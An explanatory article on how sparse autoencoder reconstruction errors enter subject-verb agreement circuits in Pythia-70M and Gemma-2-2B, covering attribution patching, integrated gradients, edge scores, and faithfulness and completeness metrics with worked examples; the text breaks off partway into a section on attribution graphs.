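# Reconstruction error and faithfulness in sparse-feature circuits for subject-verb agreement

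## What are agreement circuits and error nodes?

A language model is a neural network that gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. After "The girl that the teacher sees", a model that has learned English grammar gives "has" a higher probability than "have". After "The girls that the teacher sees", it gives "have" the higher probability. The two inputs differ only in whether the first noun is singular or plural, and four words, including another noun, separate that noun from the verb. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs, use such pairs to find the internal parts of a model that carry the subject's number (singular or plural) to the verb. Those parts and the connections between them make up an agreement circuit.

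Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, built such circuits out of features, which are directions in a model's internal activity that people can often label, for example as "plural noun". They got the features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), separate networks that learn to approximate each of the model's activation vectors as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. The approximation is never quite exact, and whatever the SAE misses goes into the circuit as an error node. An error node can push the model towards "has" or "have" just as a feature can, but nobody can interpret it. A circuit whose effect ran mostly through error nodes would therefore explain little, even if its labelled features looked sensible.

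### The agreement task

In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021) generated the test sentences from templates to rule out the possibility that a model gets the verb right merely because certain nouns and verbs often occurred together in its training data. They used six sentence structures, four of which Marks and colleagues adapted.

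| Structure | Input | Contrasting input | Correct verb for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | The parent | are / is |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | The athlete that the manager | like / likes |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | The athletes that the managers like | does / do |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | The secretary near the cars | have / has |

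In the simple structure, the subject comes right before its verb. The same is true within a relative clause, where the verb's subject is "managers", although an earlier noun, "athlete", could interfere. In the two "across" structures, the subject and verb are separated by a phrase containing another noun, which linguists call an attractor. In "The key to the cabinets is", a system that agreed with the most recent noun, "cabinets", would produce "are".

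Attractors make agreement harder for language models. When Finlayson and colleagues tested GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, putting a phrase with an attractor between subject and verb weakened its preference for the correct verb. Two adverbs in the same place made little difference, even though they added just as many tokens, so distance alone does not explain the effect. They also found that GPT-2 relied on two distinct mechanisms, one active only when subject and verb were adjacent. A circuit that accounts for "The parents are" may therefore not account for "The secretaries near the cars have", which is a good reason to test several structures.

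Each test item is a pair of inputs that differ only in the number of the relevant subject. To put a number on the model's preference, Marks and colleagues take the log probability of one verb form minus the log probability of the other. For the original input "The teacher" and the contrasting input "The teachers", the agreement metric is

m = log P("are") − log P("is").

The metric rises as the model moves towards the verb that suits the contrasting input. Other researchers subtract in the opposite order, or use logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. Logits give the same difference, because converting them to log probabilities subtracts the same amount from every token's logit. The metric measures only the margin between two words, so a model could get an excellent score while assigning both "has" and "have" a very low probability.

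### From the subject to the verb

The models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers and keep one running vector for each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this vector, the residual stream, as a communication channel. It starts as the embedding, a vector that represents the token. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers.

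Each layer adds two vectors to that sum, the attention output and the MLP output. An attention layer consists of several heads working in parallel, each of which copies information from the residual streams of earlier tokens into that of the current token. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that transforms the vector at each position separately.

MLPs do not move information between positions, so attention has to carry the number of "girl" forward to "sees", the position from which the model predicts the verb. In Pythia-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, a single attention head carries most of this information. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) describes a circuit in which some MLP neurons amplify the number signal at the subject, the head carries it to the end of the input, and other neurons turn it into a preference for one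 verb form, though a few of them work against the correct form.

A circuit here is a small part of the model's full graph of computations that accounts for its behaviour on one task. The nodes are units of computation, and the edges are the influences of one unit on another. The same unit at two token positions counts as two nodes, because its computations at "girl" and at "sees" are different steps.

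### Why features instead of neurons

Many early circuits used whole attention heads and MLPs as nodes, and *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) still defines a circuit as a path through such components. But a head does many things on many inputs, so knowing that it matters for agreement doesn't tell us what it computes. The obvious finer unit is the neuron, a single coordinate of an activation vector.

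Individual neurons can be hard to interpret because one neuron may respond to unrelated inputs. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in the MLP of a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A possible cause is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. If this hypothesis is right, the natural units are directions in activation space, and most of them will not line up with any single neuron.

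Marks and colleagues tested whether features are easier to interpret than neurons. They asked people to rate the interpretability of features and neurons from Pythia-70M, the smaller of their two models, on a scale from 0 to 100. By "neuron" they meant any coordinate of an attention output, an MLP output or the residual stream. The 30 neurons with the largest estimated effects on agreement across a relative clause averaged 30.2, and the 30 most influential features averaged 62.3. The raters were not a random sample, as all were machine learning researchers interested in AI safety. They also tended to label units by topic and overlook grammatical patterns such as "plural nouns", which may have lowered the features' scores. The gap is large enough that the features' advantage probably holds despite these limitations. Neurons may still be useful, however. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue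 in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons taken from inside the MLP, before its output projection, work about as well as SAE features for building small circuits.

### What a sparse autoencoder leaves over

An SAE takes an activation vector x from one place in the model and splits it as follows:

x = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) vᵢ + b + ε(x)

Each vᵢ is a feature, a direction of length one in the dictionary. The feature's activation on this token, fᵢ(x), is never negative and is zero for most features. The vector b is a constant offset. The sum and the offset form the SAE's reconstruction of x, and the reconstruction error ε(x) is x minus that reconstruction. The equation therefore holds for any SAE, though a worse SAE has a larger ε(x).

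Two demands pull against each other in training. The reconstruction should be close to x, and only a few features should be active at once, since a sum of thousands of features would be no easier to understand than the original vector. The training loss adds the two together:

loss = reconstruction error + λ × sparsity penalty

The coefficient λ sets the weight of the sparsity penalty relative to the reconstruction error. The penalty may be the sum of the feature activations (an L1 penalty) or the count of active features (an L0 penalty).

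A simple case shows why some error is almost inevitable. Suppose that x consists of one dictionary direction with strength a, and that the loss uses squared error. Under an L1 penalty the loss is (a − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = a − λ/2 when a is larger than λ/2. The best reconstruction therefore falls short by λ/2, even though the dictionary contains the perfect feature. An L0 penalty does not shrink activations in this way, but it leaves out weak features. Using the feature adds λ to the loss and omitting it adds a², so the loss is lower when a direction with strength below √λ is left entirely in the error.

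An SAE usually can't reconstruct a real activation vector exactly. Because far fewer features are active than the vector has dimensions, the sums an SAE can form cover only thin slices of the space, and a typical vector lies outside all of them. The encoder also has to compute the feature activations in a single quick step. Bricken and colleagues point out that finding the best sparse combination exactly is computationally intractable in general, so the encoder only approximates it. In an earlier version of their paper, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) reported that errors accounted for 1–15% of the variance in Pythia-70M's activations.

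### Keeping the error as a node

Wherever Marks and colleagues have an SAE, they replace x in the computation with the right-hand side of the equation above, including the error ε. The two sides are equal, so the expanded graph gives exactly the same output as the original model, but each feature activation and each error is now a separate variable whose effect on the verb researchers can measure. Dropping ε and running on the reconstructions alone would produce a different model, usually a worse one, and a circuit found in it might not describe the original.

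Error nodes are useful because any part of the model's behaviour that the features do not account for shows up as an effect of these nodes instead of being left out. Marks and colleagues draw features as rectangles and error nodes as triangles in their circuit diagrams, so a reader can see where the explanation is incomplete.

A feature node is a single number attached to a fixed direction, while an error node is the whole leftover vector of one component at one token position. In Pythia-70M that vector has 512 numbers, and it can point in any direction. It might contain information about whether the subject is singular or plural, several useful signals at once, or noise. *RelP* (2025), which reuses the same agreement task to test a different way of estimating effects, also notes that error nodes are fundamentally different from single neurons because each one summarises an entire reconstruction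 error. A circuit with 90 features and 10 error nodes therefore can't usefully be called "90% interpretable".

The effect of a reconstruction error also depends on where it occurs. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) explain in *Gemma Scope* that one attention or MLP layer typically adds only a small fraction of the residual stream, so even a large error in its output is a small error in what later layers receive. An error in the residual stream itself affects everything downstream.

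### Patching and mean ablation

Researchers use two kinds of intervention to find out which nodes matter. One of them, patching, replaces a node's value with its value on the contrasting input. To patch a feature at the position of "girl", researchers run the model on "The girls that the teacher sees" and record the feature's activation there. They then run it on "The girl that the teacher sees", replace that single activation with the recorded one, and let the rest of the computation continue. If the model now favors "have" more than before, the feature carries some of the information about number. The change in the agreement metric is the node's indirect effect. Patching an error node works the same way but replaces a whole vector instead of a single number. Marks and colleagues estimate these effects from gradients because a separate run for every node would take far too long.

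Patching measures only the effect of what differs between the two inputs. A node with the same value on both inputs has an indirect effect of exactly zero, even if the model could not produce a verb without it.

Mean ablation replaces a node's value with its average over the dataset, which Marks and colleagues compute separately for each token position. Over a mix of singular and plural subjects, the average activation of a "plural noun" feature falls between its singular and plural values and no longer depends on which noun the sentence contains. The average preserves information common to all the sentences, such as the fact that the second word is a noun. Setting the node to zero would be simpler, but the node may never be zero in normal use, in which case any damage could come from the unusual value.

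Marks and colleagues use patching to find a circuit and mean ablation to test it. They ablate everything outside the circuit and measure what share of the model's preference for the correct verb remains. They call this share faithfulness.

### The two test beds

Most of the evidence on error nodes in agreement circuits comes from two models. One is Pythia-70M, a small model with six layers and 70 million parameters. Marks and colleagues trained their own SAEs for it on about two billion tokens of text, with an L1 penalty. There are 19 SAEs, one for the embeddings and one each for the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer. Each has a dictionary of 32,768 features, so the expanded graph contains about 620,000 features and 19 error nodes at every token position.

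Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google, has 26 layers. Its SAEs come from Gemma Scope, a collection which Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained. They use an L0 penalty and a JumpReLU encoder, which sets any activation below a learned threshold to zero. Gemma Scope offers SAEs of varying sparsity for each location, and Marks and colleagues chose those with close to 100 active features per token and a dictionary of 16,384 features. They left out the embeddings, for which only experimental SAEs existed. This gives 78 SAEs, and so 78 error nodes per token position. Some features fire mainly on the special token that opens every text and have large effects on the output that Marks and colleagues could not interpret.

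The SAEs are applied at slightly different points in the two models. In Pythia-70M, the attention SAEs reconstruct the vector that the attention layer adds to the residual stream. In Gemma-2-2B, they reconstruct the combined outputs of the heads before the final projection, and the MLP SAEs reconstruct the MLP output after a normalisation step. "Attention error" therefore means something slightly different in each model, so a difference between their scores need not come from model size.

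## How is an error node scored and connected?

Marks and colleagues put errors through the same procedure as features. It starts from a set of sentence pairs, the model with its SAEs, and the agreement metric m:

1. Run the model on the original ("clean") input and on the contrasting ("patch") input, and store the value of every feature and every error at every token position.
2. Work backwards from the metric to get its gradient at each node, which is the rate at which m changes as that node's value changes.
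3. Combine the gradients with the stored values to estimate each node's indirect effect. Average the estimates over the sentence pairs, and keep the nodes whose average exceeds a threshold in absolute value.
4. Score the edges between the remaining nodes in a similar way, and keep those above a second threshold.

Errors need special treatment, partly because each one comes from a subtraction, and backpropagating gradients through that subtraction causes problems.

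### Exact and estimated effects

The exact indirect effect of a node a is

IE(a) = m(clean input, with a set to a_patch) − m(clean input)

where a_patch is the node's value on the contrasting input. Exact patching can skip most of the 620,000 or so features at a token position, which are zero on both inputs, but the averages that Marks and colleagues report for their Pythia-70M SAEs still add up to about 1,900 active features per position. At one run per node, a pair of six-word inputs would take thousands of runs.

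Attribution patching replaces all those runs with a single straight-line estimate:

IE_atp(a) = ∇ₐm(a_clean) · (a_patch − a_clean)

The estimate is the gradient at the clean value times the change in the node. Two forward passes, one per input, and one backward pass give the estimate for every node at once. It is exact when m is a linear function of a, but can be very inaccurate when m is nonlinear. Suppose m = a², with a clean value of 0 and a patch value of 2. The true effect is 4, but the gradient at 0 is 0, so the estimate is 0. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* gives this kind of failure as the reason for using integrated gradients instead.

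Integrated gradients take the average gradient at N points along the line between the two values:

IE_ig(a) = (1/N) Σ_α ∇ₐm(α a_clean + (1 − α) a_patch) · (a_patch − a_clean)

Marks and colleagues use N = 10, with α running from 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. For m = a² the average gradient is 2.2 and the estimate is 4.4, which is close to the true 4. (It comes out slightly high because the ten points include the patch value but not the clean one.)

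The extra accuracy takes more than ten times as much compute. Moving one node along its line also moves any node downstream of it, so the two need separate passes. The extra compute therefore grows with both the number of steps and the depth of the model.

### A number for a feature, a dot product for an error

Write g for the gradient of m with respect to the activation vector x. Raising a feature's activation fᵢ moves x along the feature's direction vᵢ, so the gradient for that feature is the single number g · vᵢ. Its attribution-patching score is one number times another:

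feature score = (g · vᵢ) × (fᵢ,patch − fᵢ,clean)

The error is added to x directly, so its gradient is g itself, and its score is a dot product over the whole vector:

error score = g · (ε_patch − ε_clean)

In Pythia-70M, the error's score is a sum of 512 products. The feature scores and the error score of one component add up to g · (x_patch − x_clean), the score of the whole activation vector, because the offset b is the same on both inputs and cancels. Under attribution patching, the error's score is therefore the part of the component's estimated effect that its features do not account for. The exact effects of the features and the error need not add up to the component's exact effect.

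An error's size is a poor predictor of its score, as a two-dimensional example shows. The SAE in this example has one feature, v = (1, 0), and no offset. Its encoder outputs the first coordinate, so the second always goes into the error.

| | Clean | Patch | Change | Gradient | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature activation | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Error | (0, 0.2) | (0, 1.2) | (0, 1) | (0.5, 1) | 1.0 |
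| Whole activation | (1, 0.2) | (3, 1.2) | (2, 1) | (0.5, 1) | 2.0 |

The error makes up about 4% of the activation's squared length on the clean input and 14% on the contrasting one, but it accounts for half of the total effect. It changes half as much as the feature does, but the metric is twice as sensitive to change along the error's direction. The reconstruction loss depends only on the error's length, so that sensitivity does not affect SAE training.

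Real SAEs show the same mismatch. The Pythia-70M SAE for the attention output of layer 4 leaves 17% of the variance unexplained, but replacing that output with its reconstruction raises the model's loss on ordinary text by only 0.01. The SAE for the residual stream after layer 3 leaves 4% unexplained, but using its reconstruction raises the loss by 0.58. Part of this gap arises because all later computation depends on the residual stream. Still, the percentage of unexplained variance does not reliably predict an error node's score.

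Opposite effects can also cancel out in a dot product. If the gradient in the example were (0.5, −1), the error would score −1.0 and cancel the feature's effect completely. Similarly, a single error node that contains two strong signals with opposite effects on the verb may score close to zero and drop out of the circuit.

Conversely, a high threshold may exaggerate the importance of errors relative to features, because each feature must meet it individually. For agreement across a relative clause in Pythia-70M, Marks and colleagues set the threshold at 0.1 and got a circuit of 86 nodes. Ten features with an effect of 0.02 each would fall below that threshold. If the SAE had failed to learn those ten directions, one error node would combine their effects into a score of 0.2 and stay in the circuit.

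### Getting the gradients right

Replacing each activation x with its decomposition, Σᵢ fᵢvᵢ + b + ε, lets automatic differentiation compute a gradient for every fᵢ and for ε.

A naive implementation of this gives every feature a gradient of zero. It computes the reconstruction x̂ and subtracts it from x to get the error, so the value passed to the rest of the model is x̂ + (x − x̂). Each feature's contribution appears twice in that sum, with opposite signs. In the two-dimensional example, raising the feature activation from 1 to 1.1 raises the first coordinate of the reconstruction by 0.1 and lowers the first coordinate of the error by 0.1. Nothing downstream changes, so the feature seems to have no influence on the verb.

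A stop-gradient fixes this by treating the error as a constant during the backward pass. A small change in the feature then changes the reconstruction but not the error, so the gradient is g · vᵢ, as it should be.

But with the error frozen, a node earlier in the model can affect later layers only through the features. In the example, anything an earlier layer adds to the second coordinate would appear to have no effect, even though the model is more sensitive to that coordinate than to the first. Marks and colleagues correct this with a pass-through gradient. When the backward pass reaches the SAE, they copy the gradient for the activation after the decomposition directly to the activation before it, so earlier nodes get the same gradient as in the unmodified model.

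They describe a simpler way to compute the node scores but don't use it. One can run the ordinary model, get g by backpropagation, and apply the two score formulas above. Attribution patching needs no special method for error nodes, because the gradient for the error is the gradient for the activation it belongs to.

### How close the estimates come to true patching

Marks and colleagues compared attribution patching and integrated gradients with exact patching in Pythia-70M, using 30 inputs from their data on agreement across a relative clause. They plotted features and errors separately for each component. Attribution patching was generally accurate for both features and errors. It failed mainly in the layer 0 MLP and the early residual stream, where it underestimated the true effects. Integrated gradients were much more accurate there, so the main experiments use them.

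The best check on error nodes in Gemma-2-2B is *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, an AI Safety Camp project report by Kutsyk, Hua and colleagues. On the same agreement task, they patched the residual-stream errors one at a time and compared the effects with attribution-patching estimates at the two token positions where the most important errors occur, which are "that" and "hate" in "The girls that the assistants hate". The estimates correlated almost perfectly with the true effects, but they stayed flat over some stretches of layers where the true effects varied.

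Attribution patching was chosen over integrated gradients partly because early error nodes had very weak scores. That reasoning is a little circular on its own, since attribution patching gives scores that are too low in the early layers of Pythia-70M. The direct comparison with patching is a better argument for the choice.

A high correlation supports a ranking of error nodes by importance, but it doesn't show that the estimated effect sizes are right. Kutsyk and colleagues say in a footnote that they mean "tight correlation" rather than "small absolute difference". An estimator that halved every effect would correlate perfectly with true patching. If it halved the effects of errors but not of features, its estimate of the errors' share of the total would be wrong.

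Feature effects have to be estimated, but error nodes are few enough that estimates are much less necessary. Pythia-70M has 19 error nodes per token position, and in a six-word input that begins with the same word in both versions, only five positions can differ. Patching every error node exactly would therefore take 95 runs per pair, which is easy for a model of this size. For Gemma-2-2B, it would take 390 runs, again excluding the opening token.

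### Cheaper and better estimators

Relevance patching, the method that *RelP* introduces, keeps the change in the node but replaces the gradient with a different coefficient ρ:

IE_relp(a) = ρ · (a_patch − a_clean)

The coefficient comes from layer-wise relevance propagation, a technique for tracing a network's output back to its inputs. It uses a backward pass that holds certain factors constant, including the attention weights, the divisor in each normalisation layer, and the nonlinear factor in each MLP's activation function. This makes the corresponding parts of the network act as linear maps during the backward pass. Like attribution patching, the method requires two forward passes and one backward pass.

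Relevance patching improved most over attribution patching on indirect object identification, a task in which the model has to work out who received something. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with exact patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for relevance patching. Gains on attention outputs were smaller. These tests scored the outputs of whole components, not SAE errors, so they are only indirect evidence about error nodes. In the agreement circuits of Pythia-70M, relevance patching did about as well as ten-step integrated gradients in circuit faithfulness. A drawback of relevance patching is that researchers have to choose suitable propagation rules for each architecture.

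Another option is to keep the gradient and correct for curvature. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write δ for the change in a node and H for the matrix of second derivatives of the metric. The largest part of the discrepancy between attribution patching and the true effect is then usually

½ δᵀHδ

For m = a², this term is 4, which is exactly the amount attribution patching missed. Computing the term doesn't require building the whole matrix and takes about three times as much compute as a single backward pass. Dividing the term's size by the size of the original estimate gives a reliability score. When the score is close to 1, curvature could change the estimate's magnitude or even its sign.

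Zhang and Wang also found that most of the curvature comes from the network downstream of the patched component and is almost unrelated to the component's own curvature. They leave open how much the nonlinearity of an SAE's encoder would add. Encoders matter for edges, but they shouldn't matter for an error node's score, because the expanded graph computes the same output as the original model. Patching an error just changes an activation vector, and no encoder affects what happens between that vector and the verb.

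*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) patches a small sample of components exactly and uses the discrepancies between the exact and estimated effects to correct the estimates for the rest. The paper leaves tests on sparse features to future work, but the method would suit feature circuits well because there are so many features to score.

### Scoring an edge

An edge should capture the influence of one node on another that does not pass through anything in between. For an upstream node u and a downstream node d, Marks and colleagues imagine setting u to its patch value, holding every intermediate node at its clean value, and letting only d respond. The edge's weight is the effect of that response on the metric. They estimate it as

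edge score = ∇_d m · ∇_u d · (u_patch − u_clean)

where ∇_u d is the gradient of d with respect to u, with the intermediate nodes treated as constants. From right to left, the formula takes the change in u, converts it into a change in d, and converts that into a change in the metric.

If d is a feature, the change in d is a single number. If d is an error in Pythia-70M, it is a vector of 512 numbers, and working out each one separately would take 512 backward passes. A standard identity avoids this. For any constant row vector A,

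A ∇_u d = ∇_u (A d)

So Marks and colleagues first compute ∇_d m and freeze it as A. Then A d is a single number, and one more backward pass gives its gradient with respect to u, for a total of two backward passes instead of hundreds. In the two-dimensional example, A is (0.5, 1), so A d is half the error's first coordinate plus its second. If raising an upstream feature by 1 moves the error by (0, 0.6), the gradient of that sum is 0.6, and the edge score for a change of 1 in the feature is also 0.6.

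The gradient ∇_u d can also be inaccurate when d belongs to an SAE, because it doesn't account for changes in which features are active. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, tested this on Pythia SAEs that keep only a fixed number of features per token (16 in those for Pythia-70M). Switching off one feature changed which features were active in the next layer in 74–89% of cases. On one pair of layers in Pythia-70M, first-order predictions of the change in the next layer's feature activations had a median relative error of 0.739, where predicting no change would give an error of 1. Choosing the active features again after the predicted shift reduced the error to 0.121.

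The Pythia-70M SAEs of Marks and colleagues are probably less affected. Their features switch on gradually from zero, and in a pair of SAEs of this type, Li found that features crossing zero accounted for only about 5% of the squared change. The Gemma Scope SAEs may be more affected, because a JumpReLU feature jumps from zero to a value above its threshold.

An edge into an error node can include influence that belongs to a feature already in the dictionary. Suppose a "plural noun" feature is off for "girl" and on for "girls". A tiny upstream change to the clean input, "girl", does not turn the feature on, so the estimated edge into the feature is zero. The model's activation still moves slightly in the feature's direction, but the reconstruction does not, so the movement counts as a change in the error.

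In Li's work, re-selecting the features predicted them better but predicted the change in the model's output on subject-verb agreement less accurately than the original first-order method did. The features that switched on or off added up to a larger change in the activation than actually occurred in the model. The error has to change in the opposite direction to make up the difference, so large changes in the features and the error can partly cancel.

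### What a strong edge into an error node means

Kutsyk and colleagues point out that the layer 24 error node is unusual in the Gemma-2-2B circuit for agreement across a relative clause. It is the only error node in the circuit with a negative effect, meaning that patching it pushes the model away from the verb that suits the contrasting input. Yet two features have positive edges into it that are among the strongest in the circuit.

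The error node can have strong incoming edges and still have a small score, because its score depends on the total change in the error, while each edge covers only the part of that change due to one upstream node. If two features contribute +1 each and everything else contributes −2.5, the node scores −0.5. A strong edge means that the upstream node would have a large effect on the verb if it acted through this error alone. It does not make the error important in its own right, and Kutsyk and colleagues make the same point about another error node, in layer 20.

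The weight of an edge into an error node also doesn't show what passes along it. An error can change in hundreds of directions, and the weight reduces that change to one number, so many quite different changes would give the same weight. An edge into a feature is easy to interpret because a feature can only go up or down. If the feature detects plural nouns, for example, the edge makes the model represent more or less plurality.

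This can make a path appear in the diagram where none exists in the model. Suppose an error has two coordinates, each coordinate changes by 1 between the two inputs, and each change raises the metric by 1. An upstream feature u changes only the first coordinate, and a later feature w depends only on the second. The edge from u to the error has a weight of 1. If the second coordinate's whole effect on the metric goes through w, the edge from the error to w also has a weight of 1. The diagram then shows a strong path from u through the error to w, but changing u has no effect on w. This cannot happen with a feature in place of the error, because a feature has only one number to receive and pass on.

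The same caution applies to the chains of strong edges that Kutsyk and colleagues noticed between error nodes in successive layers of the Gemma-2-2B circuit. Such a chain might be one signal moving up through the residual stream, or different signals that happen to share the same nodes. To tell these apart, researchers would have to examine the error vectors and check whether the direction that one node changes is the direction that the next one depends on.

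## How are faithfulness and completeness defined?

Node and edge scores estimate the effect of one change at a time. They don't show whether the selected nodes can produce the right verb together. To test that, Marks and colleagues leave the circuit's nodes alone, mean-ablate all the others, and compute

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Each m is the agreement metric averaged over a set of test sentences:

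- m(M) is the average for the full model, with nothing ablated.
- m(∅) is the average for the empty circuit, with every node ablated.
- m(C) is the average when only the nodes of the circuit C keep working normally.

The numerator is the circuit's gain over the fully ablated model, and the denominator is the full model's gain. The metric has to compare the correct verb with the incorrect one in the same order for every sentence, or singular and plural sentences would cancel out in the average. Either order works, because reversing it changes the sign of both the numerator and the denominator.

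The test sentences are not used to find the circuit. Arora and colleagues, who follow the same procedure, use 300 sentence pairs to find each circuit and 40 others to test it. Nodes in early layers tend to respond to particular words, and the test sentences contain different words, so Marks and colleagues leave the first third of the circuit out of the evaluation.

The formula tests only nodes, so every connection between two surviving nodes keeps working, whether or not it appears in the circuit diagram. This can make a circuit look better than it is. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found that circuits of attention heads and MLPs can look far more accurate when the selected components keep all their outgoing connections than when they keep only the selected connections.

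### Why the baseline is a mean-ablated model

With every node at its average, the model gives the same output for every sentence of a given structure, whether the subject is singular or plural.

The baseline can be nonzero. Suppose the ablated model always favors "is" over "are" by 1, and three quarters of the test sentences have singular subjects. The model scores 1 on those sentences and −1 on the rest, averaging 0.5. The formula subtracts this baseline from both the circuit's score and the full model's, so the circuit gets no credit for the constant preference.

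*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) also used averages, because setting nodes to zero gave noisy results. The paper studied how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

Replacing an activation with its average removes only the information that varies across the sentences averaged. In Wang and colleagues' test sentences, one name always appears twice, and an average over those sentences would have preserved that clue. They therefore averaged over sentences with three different names. Similarly, if every subject in an agreement dataset were plural, the average activation of a "plural noun" feature would be its usual value for plural subjects, so ablating the feature this way would not remove the information that the subject is plural.

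The averages also have to be specific to token position. Suppose the dataset contains sentences like "The secretaries near the cars", and half the nouns in each noun position are plural. A "plural noun" feature that activates at 4 on plural nouns and 0 elsewhere has an average of 2 at each of the two noun positions and 0 at the other three. A single average over all five positions would be 0.8, and ablating with that value would add a weak, false plural-noun signal at "The", "near" and "the".

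Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found that faithfulness scores are highly sensitive to seemingly minor changes in how researchers ablate.

### Completeness and a worked example

Completeness is the same ratio for the circuit's complement, M \ C, which contains every node outside the circuit:

completeness = (m(M \ C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Despite the name, a low completeness score is good, because it means the rest of the model can do little of the task once the circuit is ablated.

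| Nodes that keep working | Average metric | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.0 | 2.5 / 2.5 | 1 |
| None | 0.5 | 0 / 2.5 | 0 |
| The circuit | 1.025 | 0.525 / 2.5 | faithfulness 0.21 |
| Everything outside the circuit | 0.6 | 0.1 / 2.5 | completeness 0.04 |

Faithfulness measures margin, not accuracy, so a circuit with a faithfulness of 0.21 can still give the correct verb a higher probability than the incorrect one. On a sentence with exactly the average margin, the odds in favor of the correct verb would be about 20 to 1 for the full model, 2.8 to 1 for the circuit, and 1.6 to 1 for the ablated model.

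If each node added a fixed amount to the metric, faithfulness and completeness would sum to 1. Here they sum to 0.25, so three quarters of the model's gain over the baseline appears only when the nodes inside and outside the circuit are both intact. The completeness of 0.04 therefore does not mean that the circuit accounts for 96% of the gain. One would expect this result if the subject's number passes through a chain of nodes and the circuit includes only some of them, because ablating either set would break the chain.

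### Scores below 0 and above 1

Both scores can fall outside the range from 0 to 1, because some nodes push the model towards the wrong verb. Suppose the baseline is 0.5, helpful nodes add 3.5 to the metric and harmful nodes subtract 1.0, giving 3.0 for the full model. A circuit of only the helpful nodes reaches 4.0, for a faithfulness of 1.4. Its complement, the harmful nodes, falls to −0.5, so the circuit's completeness is −0.4. A faithfulness above 1 means the circuit favors the correct verb more strongly than the model does, probably because it lacks something that weakens this preference in the model, so it isn't better than a faithfulness of 1.

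A circuit can easily include harmful nodes, because the threshold applies to the absolute value of a node's effect. If the circuit includes them but omits the helpful nodes that outweigh them, faithfulness can fall below 0. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports a faithfulness of −0.85 for one GPT-2 circuit for a three-person version of the indirect-object task, tested on the kind of sentence used to find it.

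The ratio also becomes unstable when the full model does barely better than the baseline. If the denominator were 0.1 instead of 2.5, a change of 0.05 in the circuit's metric would move its faithfulness by 0.5.

### Removing parts of the circuit

Wang and colleagues define faithfulness as the absolute difference |F(M) − F(C)| between the model and the circuit, where F is the average logit difference between the two names. F was 3.56 for GPT-2 small and 0.46 lower for their circuit of 26 attention heads. They describe this as 87% of the model's performance, but that isn't equivalent to a faithfulness of 0.87 under Marks and colleagues' formula, which includes an ablated baseline.

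Their idea of completeness is much stricter. A complete circuit should continue to behave like the model when researchers damage both in the same way. For every subset K of the circuit, the incompleteness score

|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|

should be small. If K is empty, this just compares the circuit with the full model. If K is the whole circuit, it compares the empty circuit with the complement, and the difference is the numerator of completeness as Marks and colleagues define it. So their two scores cover only the two extreme choices of K. A circuit with 86 nodes has about 8 × 10²⁵ subsets.

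The extremes can miss a backup path. Suppose node s detects the subject's number and passes it to nodes A and B, either of which is enough to produce the model's full preference for the correct verb. A researcher finds the circuit {s, A} but overlooks B.

| Nodes that keep working | Average metric |
|---|---|
| s, A and B (the full model) | 3.0 |
| s and A (the circuit) | 3.0 |
| B (everything outside the circuit) | 0.5 |
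| None | 0.5 |
| s (the circuit without A) | 0.5 |
| s and B (the model without A) | 3.0 |

The circuit gets a perfect faithfulness of 1 and a perfect completeness of 0, because B has no number information to pass on once s is ablated. But removing A cuts the circuit's metric to 0.5 and leaves the model's at 3.0, so the incompleteness score is 2.5. The example works only because A and B share s. If each had its own number detector, the complement would do the whole task by itself, and a completeness of 1 would reveal the missing path.

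This arrangement is plausible for agreement. Marks and colleagues describe two pathways in their circuits for agreement across a relative clause, and both begin with features that detect the number of the main subject. If B were an error node, a circuit containing only features could score perfectly even though that node could take over from A.

When Wang and colleagues ablated all the heads that normally copy the right name to the output, the logit difference dropped by only 5% because backup heads took over. They added these backup heads to the circuit and then tested a sample of subsets, since testing every one was impossible. Random subsets and whole groups of similar heads gave small incompleteness scores. But the circuit failed the strict version of the test, because a greedy search that built up K one node at a time to maximize the score found subsets with scores of up to 3.09, or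 87% of the model's original logit difference.

### Influence through features in attribution graphs

Completeness has yet another meaning for attribution graphs, which trace how a model arrives at its output on a single prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) build these graphs in *Circuit Tracing* with cross-layer transcoders, which are related to SAEs. Each transcoder feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and helps reconstruct the MLP outputs from that layer onwards. An error node represents the part of an MLP output that the reconstruction misses. It is constant for the prompt and has no incoming edges, unlike the error nodes of Marks and colleagues.

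To measure influence, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge weight and rescale each node's incoming edges so that they sum to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its edges. If A is the matrix of rescaled edges, the total over paths of every length is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

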